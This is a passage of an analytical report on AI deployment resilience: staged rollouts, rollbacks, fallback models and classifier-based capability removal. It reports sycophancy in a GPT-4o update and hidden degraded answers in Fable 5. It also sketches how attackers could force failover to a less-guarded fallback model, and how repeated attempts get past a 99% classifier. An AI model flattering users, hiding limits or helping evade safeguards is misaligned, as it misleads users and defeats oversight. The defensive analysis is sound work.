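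A slower rollout might have helped. The evidence that convinced OpenAI arrived within three days, so if the company had spent a week at 5%, it could have seen the problem while 95% of users still had the old version. But fewer users would have complained, and OpenAI might have discounted their complaints, as it had already discounted one mild warning.

OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even without a precise measurement
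- add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to testers' impressions
- in some cases, let volunteers try a version before launch
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations

None of these slows the rollout. Volunteers may also be unusually keen on the product, which would make them poor judges of whether it flatters people.

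Outsiders cannot easily tell whether later releases followed the reforms. Published sycophancy scores can show that OpenAI measures the problem, but not that a bad score or a tester's unease can stop a launch. OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o that August and restored it after protests, which is not encouraging, although its promise had been about updates rather than retirements.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

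In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI tried the update on a small group and misread the result. The security company CrowdStrike skipped this stage when it sent out an update with a fault that a small trial would almost certainly have caught. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a new file of detection rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The file was for Falcon, its software that watches for attacks from deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices.

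CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. Until July, every rule of this type had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, which made Falcon try to read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

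The mismatch had existed since February. The tests and several earlier releases had not exposed it because they all used rules that left the 21st value unspecified. The fault was rarely triggered, but the new file triggered it on any computer that received the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a thousand computers first, it would have discovered the fault within minutes.

CrowdStrike considered the file configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification tests for each new version of Falcon used the rule files current that day, so the tests could not cover files CrowdStrike sent out later.

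Withdrawing the file did little for computers that already had it. Falcon starts early when Windows boots, so an affected computer could crash again before downloading a correction. Staff often had to restart machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the computers running Falcon were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a test group first, then to larger and larger groups, and waits at each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules. The company also corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review the software.

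The developer of a hosted chatbot can reverse an update on its own servers. An update could be harder to reverse on a model in a car or a factory robot, or on an agent that administers the network engineers would use to replace it.

It's tempting to release changes to system prompts, routing rules and default settings without stages, as CrowdStrike did with its rules, because they don't involve a new model. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. For any change that could make Claude less capable in exchange for something else, it now promises gradual rollouts, a wider set of tests, and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users.

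### Working out which change to reverse

A developer can only reverse the right change if it knows which one caused the fault. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three separate faults in the systems that run its models:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Requests went to servers meant for much longer prompts | Fix on September 4, complete by September 18 |
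| Wrong server setting | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks from September 4 to 12 |

The routing error at first affected only about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change, according to Anthropic's postmortem. It had no good way to match online complaints with recent changes to its systems.

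The three faults caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. One user might see a stray Chinese character while another got a slightly worse answer and a third noticed nothing. Together, the reports looked like random decline with no single cause. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

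The compiler, which translates code into instructions for a particular chip, occasionally made the model drop the word it should have been most likely to choose. This bug was especially confusing because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed the underlying problem was fixed.

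InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. More unit tests might have helped with the compiler bug, although an intermittent fault can pass a test by chance.

On September 12, Anthropic was still adding to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It also rolled back the suspect code for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there. This was sensible, because reversing the change had few drawbacks and waiting for proof would have left users with a possibly faulty model.

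Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, continuous checks on its live systems and better debugging tools. Yet the following spring, the reasoning default, the idle-session bug and the shorter-answers instruction in Claude Code affected different users at different times, and together they again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and resolved the last of the three problems on April 20. The 2025 remedies mainly targeted the servers, but these faults were in the product.

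Making fewer changes at once would help, but a large developer can hardly limit itself to one at a time. It can at least keep a good record of them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends logging the exact old and new versions, each trial's start, end and traffic, the measurements and any alerts. An engineer who sees complaints jump on August 29 can then look up what changed that day. If several changes could be the cause, the team can reverse all of them and restore them one by one, unless one is an urgent security fix.

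### Checking before release and reversing afterwards

Testing each update more strictly means fewer updates have to be reversed later, but it also delays or rejects good ones. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg in a hole. The robot's software kept learning and producing new versions. In each of four runs, the researchers damaged three of these versions by adding random noise to the weights.

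In one group of runs, a gate tested each new version in 30 practice attempts and accepted it only if it scored no more than 10% below the current version. A second group accepted every new version but returned to the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. A third group accepted every new version and never went back.

The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, but the researchers had chosen enough noise to make failure almost certain. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, though some of those may have been worse than their predecessors. The rollback rule caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in a single run, where the loss in performance stayed just under the rule's fixed 15% limit.

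Qin and colleagues conclude that a developer should use a gate first and keep rollback as a backup, which makes sense because only the gate acts before anyone is exposed to the update. Their results give surprisingly little support to rollback itself. The robot kept learning, so its performance recovered after about one more round of training with or without rollback. A hosted language model normally doesn't recover on its own between releases, so rollback should matter more for such a model.

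Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, found that caution can also have significant drawbacks. They studied simpler models that make predictions from a stream of changing data, such as weather records or electricity prices. Their system sends a retrained model 20% of the traffic and then all of it, and keeps the old model ready throughout. It goes back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if the new one does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data is corrupt.

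When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, adding these two trial stages to a simpler policy made the overall result worse on 11 of the 13 data streams and better on only one. The trials rejected many new models that would have been improvements. However, every wrong prediction carried the same penalty, and the old models were going out of date as the data changed, so keeping one longer was harmful. When the penalty for retraining was higher, the full system beat three simpler policies on four of the streams.

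A language model doesn't usually become obsolete within days, and one of its mistakes can be thousands of times worse than another. Both differences favour caution. I would not apply the 11-out-of-13 result to a medical assistant, but it is a good reason not to hold back every minor update to a spelling checker.

Both studies also show that the results depend heavily on the rule that triggers a reversal. Frequent disagreement between the new model and the old one can be a misleading trigger. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that after a real change in the world, a correct new model disagrees with an outdated one almost every time. Checking more often also raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check of noisy data could set one off by chance.

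### Restoring more than the weights

If a developer replaces model A with model B in a support assistant on Monday and goes back to A on Friday, A's weights are the same as before, but much of the system around them may have changed. An engineer may have rewritten the system prompt to suit B or changed the format in which a tool returns its results, and nobody has tested A with those changes.

The search index may have changed too. Many assistants find documents by comparing lists of numbers that a separate embedding model computes from the text. If the update replaced the embedding model, the team rebuilt the index with the new one. After a rollback, the old embedding model's numbers won't match that index, and the assistant will retrieve the wrong documents without showing an error.

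*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats the whole configuration as the thing to roll back: the code, the data, the rules for preparing that data, the weights, the prompts and the computing environment. The developer gives each tested combination its own version number and records everything it depends on. If an update causes problems, an engineer can then restore an earlier combination as a unit instead of trying to remember what else changed.

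Developers sometimes have good reason to roll back only part of a system. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* has a strict format for what one component passes to the next, and its operators log each component separately, so they can find the faulty component and reverse only that one. This keeps good changes in place, but it relies on the components being as separate as they look. Developers should also be cautious about restoring an old safety classifier, because the newer one may block an attack that the old one let through.

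Stored memory is harder to roll back because it contains things that users want to keep. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoMem* that existing tools for rewinding an agent's session don't restore information stored for the user or the application as a whole. Their system saves a copy of the entire memory each time the agent writes to it, and users can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier copy. If B recorded false information about a customer on Tuesday, the developer can return to Monday's memory. But if the customer gave a new address on Wednesday, that disappears too, so someone has to decide which later entries to put back.

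An agent rolled back in the middle of a task needs its environment restored too, because an agent that has forgotten creating a file may create it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and environment together, and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt so that the agent can avoid repeating it.

Even a complete rollback can fail if conditions outside the model have changed. In robot simulations by Qin and colleagues, returning to the previous version restored safe operation in only about 80% of cases. The researchers had introduced problems such as noisy sensors and slow motors, which presumably impaired the previous version too.

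### Keeping the old version ready to run

During a rollout, the old version (A) is still running on most of the machines, so reversal is quick. After full release, the developer will want to reuse those machines. If the service needs 1,000 machines, keeping another 1,000 ready to run A would double the cost. Keeping 100 adds 10% and lets A handle a tenth of the traffic immediately, perhaps for the customers whom the fault endangers most. Engineers can then switch the remaining machines from the new version (B) to A in batches, leaving enough running to handle the traffic.

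How long to keep this reserve depends on how long faults take to find. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within three days of starting the rollout. Anthropic needed 15 days to fix the idle-session bug in Claude Code and 30 days to correct its 2025 routing error. A developer that dismantled its old setup after a week would have been ready for only the first of these faults.

A compromise would be to keep substantial capacity for the old version for the first few days, a small reserve for a month or two, and the old weights and configuration in storage for much longer. Storage is cheap compared with running machines, but restoring a version from storage takes longer. The team should also practise switching back, because an old version that has not run for six weeks may no longer work with the current login system or database.

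An application maker has less control, since the developer may have retired the snapshot the application maker wants to return to. Sometimes the old version has the same fault or a known security flaw. The application then needs a different model.

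## Fallback models for when the main model is withdrawn

O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers before an incident, since there is little time to choose and test one during it. The obvious candidates are an older model from the same developer, another developer's model, and an open-weight model run on the application maker's own machines. The fallback can also be a procedure without AI, such as an ordinary search page or a staffed phone line.

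### Which withdrawals each fallback survives

| Fallback | Fault in the newest model | Outage at the developer | Order against one model | Order against the developer | Flaw common to language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same developer | Usually | No | Usually | No | No |
| Another developer's model | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes | No |
| Local open-weight model | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
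| Human procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback to set up because the contract, the security approval and most of the request format stay the same. This was enough in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically and without downtime. This fallback doesn't help a customer that has to stop using all of the developer's models, as the Pentagon did.

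A fallback model from another developer can still be used when the main model is withdrawn, but it requires a second contract and its own prompts and tests. No supplier can switch off a local open-weight model, though a government can still forbid companies to use it, and the application maker has to keep it running. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-weight models and found that the main difficulties lay in the software environment, configuration and deployment, not in the models themselves. A company will probably discover these problems during an emergency if it never runs its local model at other times.

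People can take over no matter what has gone wrong with the models, but they can't handle the same volume. If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and a person can answer 60, replacing it takes 167 people. If only 2% of the questions are urgent, four people can answer those while the rest wait. The staff also need to have kept in practice.

A company's own fallback doesn't help if a product it has bought depends on the withdrawn model. Forrester therefore advises companies to find out which models their suppliers use and whether those suppliers have tested fallbacks of their own.

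### How the switch works

Suppose a customer support assistant runs on model A, and the application maker has chosen model B from another developer as its fallback. An abstraction layer, which few of the projects in Kim's study had, can make the switch as follows:

1. **Detect the failure.** The layer counts errors and timeouts, and stops sending requests to A after, say, five in a row. It cannot recognise a model that responds normally but is dangerous, so engineers also need a way to turn A off by hand.
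2. **Choose a substitute.** The layer works through a list that the team wrote in advance. It skips any model that is also failing or that the company hasn't approved for this customer's data.
3. **Adapt the request.** Developers use different formats for system prompts, messages and tools. The layer translates them and substitutes a system prompt that the team has tuned for B.
4. **Send the history.** B has not seen the conversation so far, so the layer includes it.
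5. **Check the answer.** Ordinary software checks that B has filled in the required fields, called only tools that exist and kept within fixed limits, such as the largest refund. Answers that fail go to a person.
6. **Log the change.** The layer records when and why it switched and which model wrote each answer, so that the team can recheck B's work later.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested what happens when a fallback model doesn't receive the conversation history. The researchers wrote 150 conversations in which a user mentions a fact early on, such as a preference for Thai food, and asks about it later. Just before the later question, they simulated a failure of GPT-4o mini and switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 trials when it received the whole conversation, but never when it received only the last message.

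The zero was inevitable because Claude had no way of knowing the fact. Pandey and Singh's claim that this last-message method is the industry standard is doubtful. By their own account, the popular gateway LiteLLM forwards the identical request, which would normally contain the whole conversation. They also work for Metriqual, which has its own routing system. Their result is still good evidence that short conversations transfer well between two developers' formats.

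When the tests ran 100 conversations at once, a bug in the test software mixed up their histories, and the success rate fell to about 28%. In a real product, the same bug would have given some customers answers based on other people's conversations.

On another occasion, the fallback accepted only 15 requests a minute. The software retried each rejected request every two seconds, so 100 waiting conversations could produce 3,000 attempts a minute, and the fallback never recovered. Pandey and Singh solved this by making each request wait roughly twice as long after every failure, up to 30 seconds, with a small random delay so that requests didn't all return together. The fallback could still accept only 15 requests a minute, so the last of 100 users would wait almost seven minutes.

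### How answers change after a switch

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the model. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 raised accuracy from 47% to 54% on one set of queries and from 59% to 62% on another. But in 5.7% of cases, the newer model gave a wrong grade where the older one had been right.

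The switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini went much worse. Accuracy dropped from 56% to 36% on one set and from 60% to 39% on the other. Yu and colleagues write that the newer model got 28% of its predecessor's correct judgements wrong, but their accuracy figures are consistent only if this means 28% of all judgements, which is nearly half of the correct ones. Whether a swap raises or lowers accuracy can depend on the prompt. With a more structured prompt, the same switch raised average accuracy slightly, although 11.5% of judgements still went from right to wrong.

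The fallback is often an older model. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 turned 21.8% of judgements from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade, because Llama 3.1 was much better at the task. But a newer model isn't always the better choice for an existing prompt. By the same calculation, going from GPT-5 Mini back to GPT-4o Mini with the simpler prompt would turn only about 7% of judgements from right to wrong.

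It is hard to predict whether a prompt tuned for one model will work on another, so an application maker has little choice but to test its prompt on its fallback model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on a language-reasoning task and found that using prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used chess puzzles, 31 of 49 prompt transfers improved performance, 16 reduced it and two made no difference.

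Agents have a further problem because they may switch models in the middle of a job. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that the new model picks up habits from the old model's history. A small model that normally typed short product searches copied a larger model's longer searches and bought the right item. When the larger model took over from the small one, it mentioned checking its work less often than usual.

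Whether to pass on the full history therefore depends on the direction of the switch. These figures are averages across shopping, travel planning and web search:

| Switch | Tasks completed with full history | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen model to smaller | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| Smaller Qwen model to larger | 23.7% | 29.9% |

When an agent switches to a weaker fallback model, the fallback should probably receive the full history. When the main model returns, it should probably receive a summary of the fallback's work. Choi and colleagues built a system on this principle, and it generally did better than passing on the full history at every switch when the models changed repeatedly.

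But if the developer withdrew the main model because it behaved dangerously, the fallback might pick up the same behaviour from the full history. Choi and colleagues didn't test this, but their results make it plausible. Giving the fallback a summary instead would be safer, even if the agent then completes fewer tasks.

### The chance that both models fail

Let q be the chance that each of two models is unavailable, and c the correlation between their failures. The chance that both are unavailable is:

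q² + c × q(1 − q)

If the failures are independent, c is zero and only q² remains. With q at 1%, both models are unavailable 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 0.31%, or 27 hours a year. With a correlation of 1, the fallback is never available when it is needed.

There seems to be no good public estimate of c for AI providers. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) used the companies' incident records to calculate that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once for 93 minutes on September 3, 2026. If that were the only overlap in a year between two providers that were each down 1% of the time, c would be below 0.01. Ordinary outages may therefore be much less correlated than the example assumes. This gives little reassurance about withdrawals, because one decision can affect several models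 at once.

Two models that share a cloud can fail together. On July 23, 2026, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI (2026). *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of those in language model services. For ordinary outages, it may matter more that the fallback model has a different host than that it has a different developer.

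A legal order can also cover several models, as the June 2026 order did. If a government applied the same standard to every developer's newest models, an older, less capable model would be a safer fallback than another developer's newest one. A vulnerability in shared software, such as the SGLang bug behind Cloudflare's leak, can force several hosts to withdraw different models that run on it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

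Models can also share errors, even when they run on separate machines. This hardly matters during an outage, but it matters a great deal if the main model was withdrawn because its answers were wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. An application maker that chooses the most accurate substitute available may therefore get one that makes similar mistakes to the withdrawn model.

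Other tests also found that different models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82.

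Pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the chance that three or more models all fail on the same question. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one failing on each of the rest. But with the same figures, the three might never all fail together, because none fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly two fail on each of the rest.

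Chen (2026) proves this more generally in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a long list of fallbacks probably offers less protection than the pairwise correlations imply.

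*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a different brand name is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' errors directly and repeating the measurement after every update. An application maker could run a few hundred past requests through both models and count how many both get wrong.

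### When everyone switches at once

A working fallback can still fail if too many users move to it. Suppose one provider serves 60% of demand and another serves 40%. If the larger one fails and all its users move, the smaller one gets 100 requests for every 40 it usually handles, or 2.5 times its normal load. If it can handle 20% more than its normal load, it can serve 48 of those 100. More than half of all requests then fail, including many from the smaller provider's existing customers. If four companies shared the other 40% instead of one, together they would still have to handle 2.5 times their normal load.

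Providers don't seem to have much spare computing power. Willison (2026) noted in July that Anthropic had originally cited limited computing power as its reason for restricting subscribers' use of Fable 5.

Overload of this kind has happened inside a single company. OpenAI describes an incident in which its cloud provider took one copy of a ChatGPT database offline for maintenance. Traffic moved to the remaining copies and overloaded them, and automatic retries from other internal services made the overload worse. In another incident, on July 14, 2026, a routing change crowded ChatGPT's web traffic onto part of its capacity and caused about 40 minutes of errors, according to OpenAI (2026).

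The evidence that users leaving one company's service during an outage overload another's is weaker. When ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all failed on the same day in June 2024, TechCrunch's *AI apocalypse?* suggested that traffic from ChatGPT might have brought down the other two, but this was a guess. After the overlapping outages of September 2026, Mathrubhumi (2026) found no verified evidence that people leaving Claude had caused ChatGPT's failure. People do look elsewhere quickly, though. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported that a ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours led to a surge in searches for alternatives.

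The suspension of Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 should have been a good test of a fallback model, since Opus 4.8 was the natural replacement. Four days later, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for part of the morning, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The next day, paying users of Opus 4.8 received messages that it was overloaded (IsDown, *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026). The timing at most suggests that the suspension caused these problems, because Anthropic's incident records do not state a cause and Opus 4.8 had also had a brief fault on June 8, before Fable 5 was released.

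Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes a clearer case of demand overwhelming a service, an outage that occurred while many ChatGPT users were trying Claude. The API was mostly unaffected, so application makers may be better protected from a rush of new users than people who use the chatbot directly. That protection may be weaker if thousands of applications switch to the same API at once.

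An application maker can pay a provider to reserve capacity, or keep a local model that it doesn't share with other companies. It can also decide in advance which requests to drop. A hospital might keep its drug-interaction checks running and postpone its meeting summaries.

### Practising the switch

Teams can find most of these problems with a drill. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can still finish the task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. For the support assistant, the team might send 5% of real conversations to B during a quiet hour, then all of them for the next hour if nothing goes wrong. A medical application should start with stored requests, because a poor answer to a live request can hurt a patient.

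During a drill, the team should time how long the layer takes to notice the failure and how long until users get normal service. It should also compare the quality of the two models' answers. If A resolves 80% of conversations and B resolves 72%, the fallback preserves 90% of the value by that measure. The team can then use these measurements in the blast radius formula instead of guesses. Even with a good average, B may fail almost every request from one group of customers, so reviewers should look separately at the requests that A handles correctly and B does not.

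Switching back needs practice too. On July 23, OpenAI's services had recovered by 11:16 am Pacific Time, but the infrastructure provider's automatic protections against attack traffic then caused a second disruption that lasted until 2:26 pm. An application that returned all its traffic at 11:16 would have failed twice. It is safer to wait until the main model has been stable for a while and then return traffic in stages. After Fable 5 came back, agents at Cosmic stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers switched each one by hand. This avoids switching back too early, but some customers will presumably forget to do it.

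### What it costs to keep a fallback ready

A fallback costs money even when nobody uses it. The application maker has to maintain a second set of prompts, repeat its tests whenever either model changes, and perhaps pay for reserved capacity. After the June 2026 order, the lawyer Hengesbaugh recommended that companies consider spreading their work across several models, but conceded that this was "potentially costly and inefficient" (*US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*).

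The coding tool in the earlier example lost $60,000 in a 24-hour suspension because its fallback preserved only half of its value. A fallback that preserved 90% would reduce the loss to $12,000. If it cost an extra $20,000 a year, it would pay for itself if such a suspension happened at least once every 2.4 years. It would also reduce losses during ordinary outages, so it could pay for itself even if suspensions were less frequent. For a minor internal tool, a notice that the service is down may be the better choice.

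Sending the fallback model a small share of traffic every day can reduce the burden of keeping it ready. The team quickly notices when an update to the fallback breaks something, and the model does useful work in the meantime. But some users regularly get the weaker model.

### When the fallback is just as dangerous

A fallback that can do everything the main model did may also be able to cause the harm that led to the withdrawal. Anthropic argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, moving everyone to GPT-5.5 would have let customers keep working, but attackers could still have used it to find those flaws.

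In the earlier example, preparation lowered the threshold for suspension from 10% to 1%. But if 90% of the harm continues through the fallback models, suspension prevents only a tenth as much harm, and the threshold rises back to 10%.

This objection doesn't apply when the cause is an outage or a contract dispute, because the model isn't dangerous. It is moderately strong for faults that come from training, such as flattery, since developers use similar methods and their models share many errors. It is strongest when the danger comes from a general ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, that any equally capable model is likely to have. In that case the fallback should be worse at the dangerous ability, even if customers lose some of the uses they had for the main model.

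The fallback's safeguards also need testing. A local open-weight model doesn't come with the safety classifiers that a developer runs on its own servers, and the application maker may never have added any. Attackers could exploit this by making requests to the main model fail, so that the abstraction layer sends them to the less protected one. The layer should apply the same limits on tools and data whichever model is answering, and refuse high-risk requests if the fallback has no safeguard for them.

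## Removing one capability while the model stays available

If only one of a model's abilities is dangerous, the developer can block that ability instead of moving all users to a fallback. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses could stop answering questions about doses but continue translating letters.

### Six methods, from the fastest to the deepest

The times below are rough and assume that the developer already has the necessary controls in its software:

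| Method | Time to take effect | Common failure | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | The same function is available elsewhere | Switch it back on |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The model doesn't always obey | Restore the old text |
| Add or retrain a safety classifier | Hours to weeks | Missed harms and false alarms | Remove it or restore the old one |
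| Limit a function to approved users | Hours, or months if vetting is needed | An approved user misuses it | Open it to everyone |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | Other behaviour changes too | Return to the old weights |
| Erase knowledge from the weights | Weeks or longer | The knowledge comes back | Return to the old weights, if they still exist |

Disabling a tool is the most reliable method because ordinary software enforces the restriction. If an assistant has no tool for sending email, no request can make it send email. But the developer has to check whether the remaining tools allow the same action, since an agent that can run commands can delete files without a separate deletion tool.

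A developer can use the system prompt to instruct the model to decline certain requests. But models usually, not always, follow their instructions, and the developer's prompt applies only in its own products.

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard pairs a safety classifier with a probe, according to SC Media. The probe first screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse, and the classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags.

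Limiting a function to approved users keeps it available to people with a good reason to use it. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models. For Opus 5, it also considers how trustworthy an account appears, to reduce false alarms. But the dangerous function still exists, and someone could steal an approved user's login.

Retraining changes the model itself, so its side effects are harder to predict. Restoring the old weights undoes the change but also discards any improvements that came with it. Erasing knowledge is the deepest change and, as the experiments below show, the least dependable of the six methods.

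### The classifier added for Fable 5's return

Anthropic trained the new classifier during the 18 days of US controls on Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique reported by Amazon's researchers over 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

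The 99% applies only to that one technique. Even with it, if exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic answers that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked requests would presumably also draw attention to the account.

The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

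- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). Security professionals do this work too, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to recognise them.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large share.
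- Benign uses, such as debugging and analysing logs. Anthropic doesn't intend to block these.

A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. When the margin is wider, the classifier has to misjudge a dangerous request more badly before letting it through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model had.

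### How wide the margin should be

Let L be the loss if the model answers a harmful request, and B the loss if the classifier blocks a harmless one. Blocking a request is worthwhile when the probability that it is harmful exceeds:

B / (B + L)

If L is $1,000 and B is $10, the classifier should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback model answers the blocked request and preserves 80% of its value, B drops to $2 and the threshold to 0.2%. A good fallback therefore justifies a wider margin. It also means many more false alarms: among requests right at that threshold, 499 out of 500 are harmless. (This assumes that the fallback gives attackers no useful help.)

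When misuse is rare, most flagged conversations are false alarms. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones. It also wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining conversations. At those rates, if 100 conversations in a million were harmful (an invented figure), Claude would flag 78 of them and almost 10,000 harmless ones.

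That is tolerable for a system that sends conversations to reviewers, since it also gives each conversation a priority score and the user has already received an answer. It would be much worse if each flag blocked a customer. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harms that both systems miss.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing frontier language models and initially hid from users when the limits applied, to try to avoid false alarms. Anthropic's description, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three methods: changing the prompt, light fine-tuning, and steering vectors, which adjust the model's activations. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

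Anthropic abandoned the hidden limits within 48 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible fallbacks. The change seems right, if only because customers who aren't told that they're getting a deliberately worse answer can't switch to another model or report a mistake.

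### How much performance the new classifier cost

Mercor, a company that tests AI models, ran the same benchmarks on Fable 5 before and after the suspension. The figures come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*:

| Test | June release | After return |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
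| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from live system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The June score for software engineering had a margin of error of 6.2 points. If the later score had a similar margin, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 9 points, so the drop of almost 11 is probably real. The drop was concentrated in debugging, where Fable 5 lost about three quarters of its lead over Opus 4.8. Mercor attributes this to the new classifier. Tasks unrelated to code hardly changed, which fits that explanation well. But Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so much of this loss came from requests the company would have preferred to allow.

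The measured loss also depends on how the tester scores blocked requests. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers counted, but much lower when blocks counted as failures.

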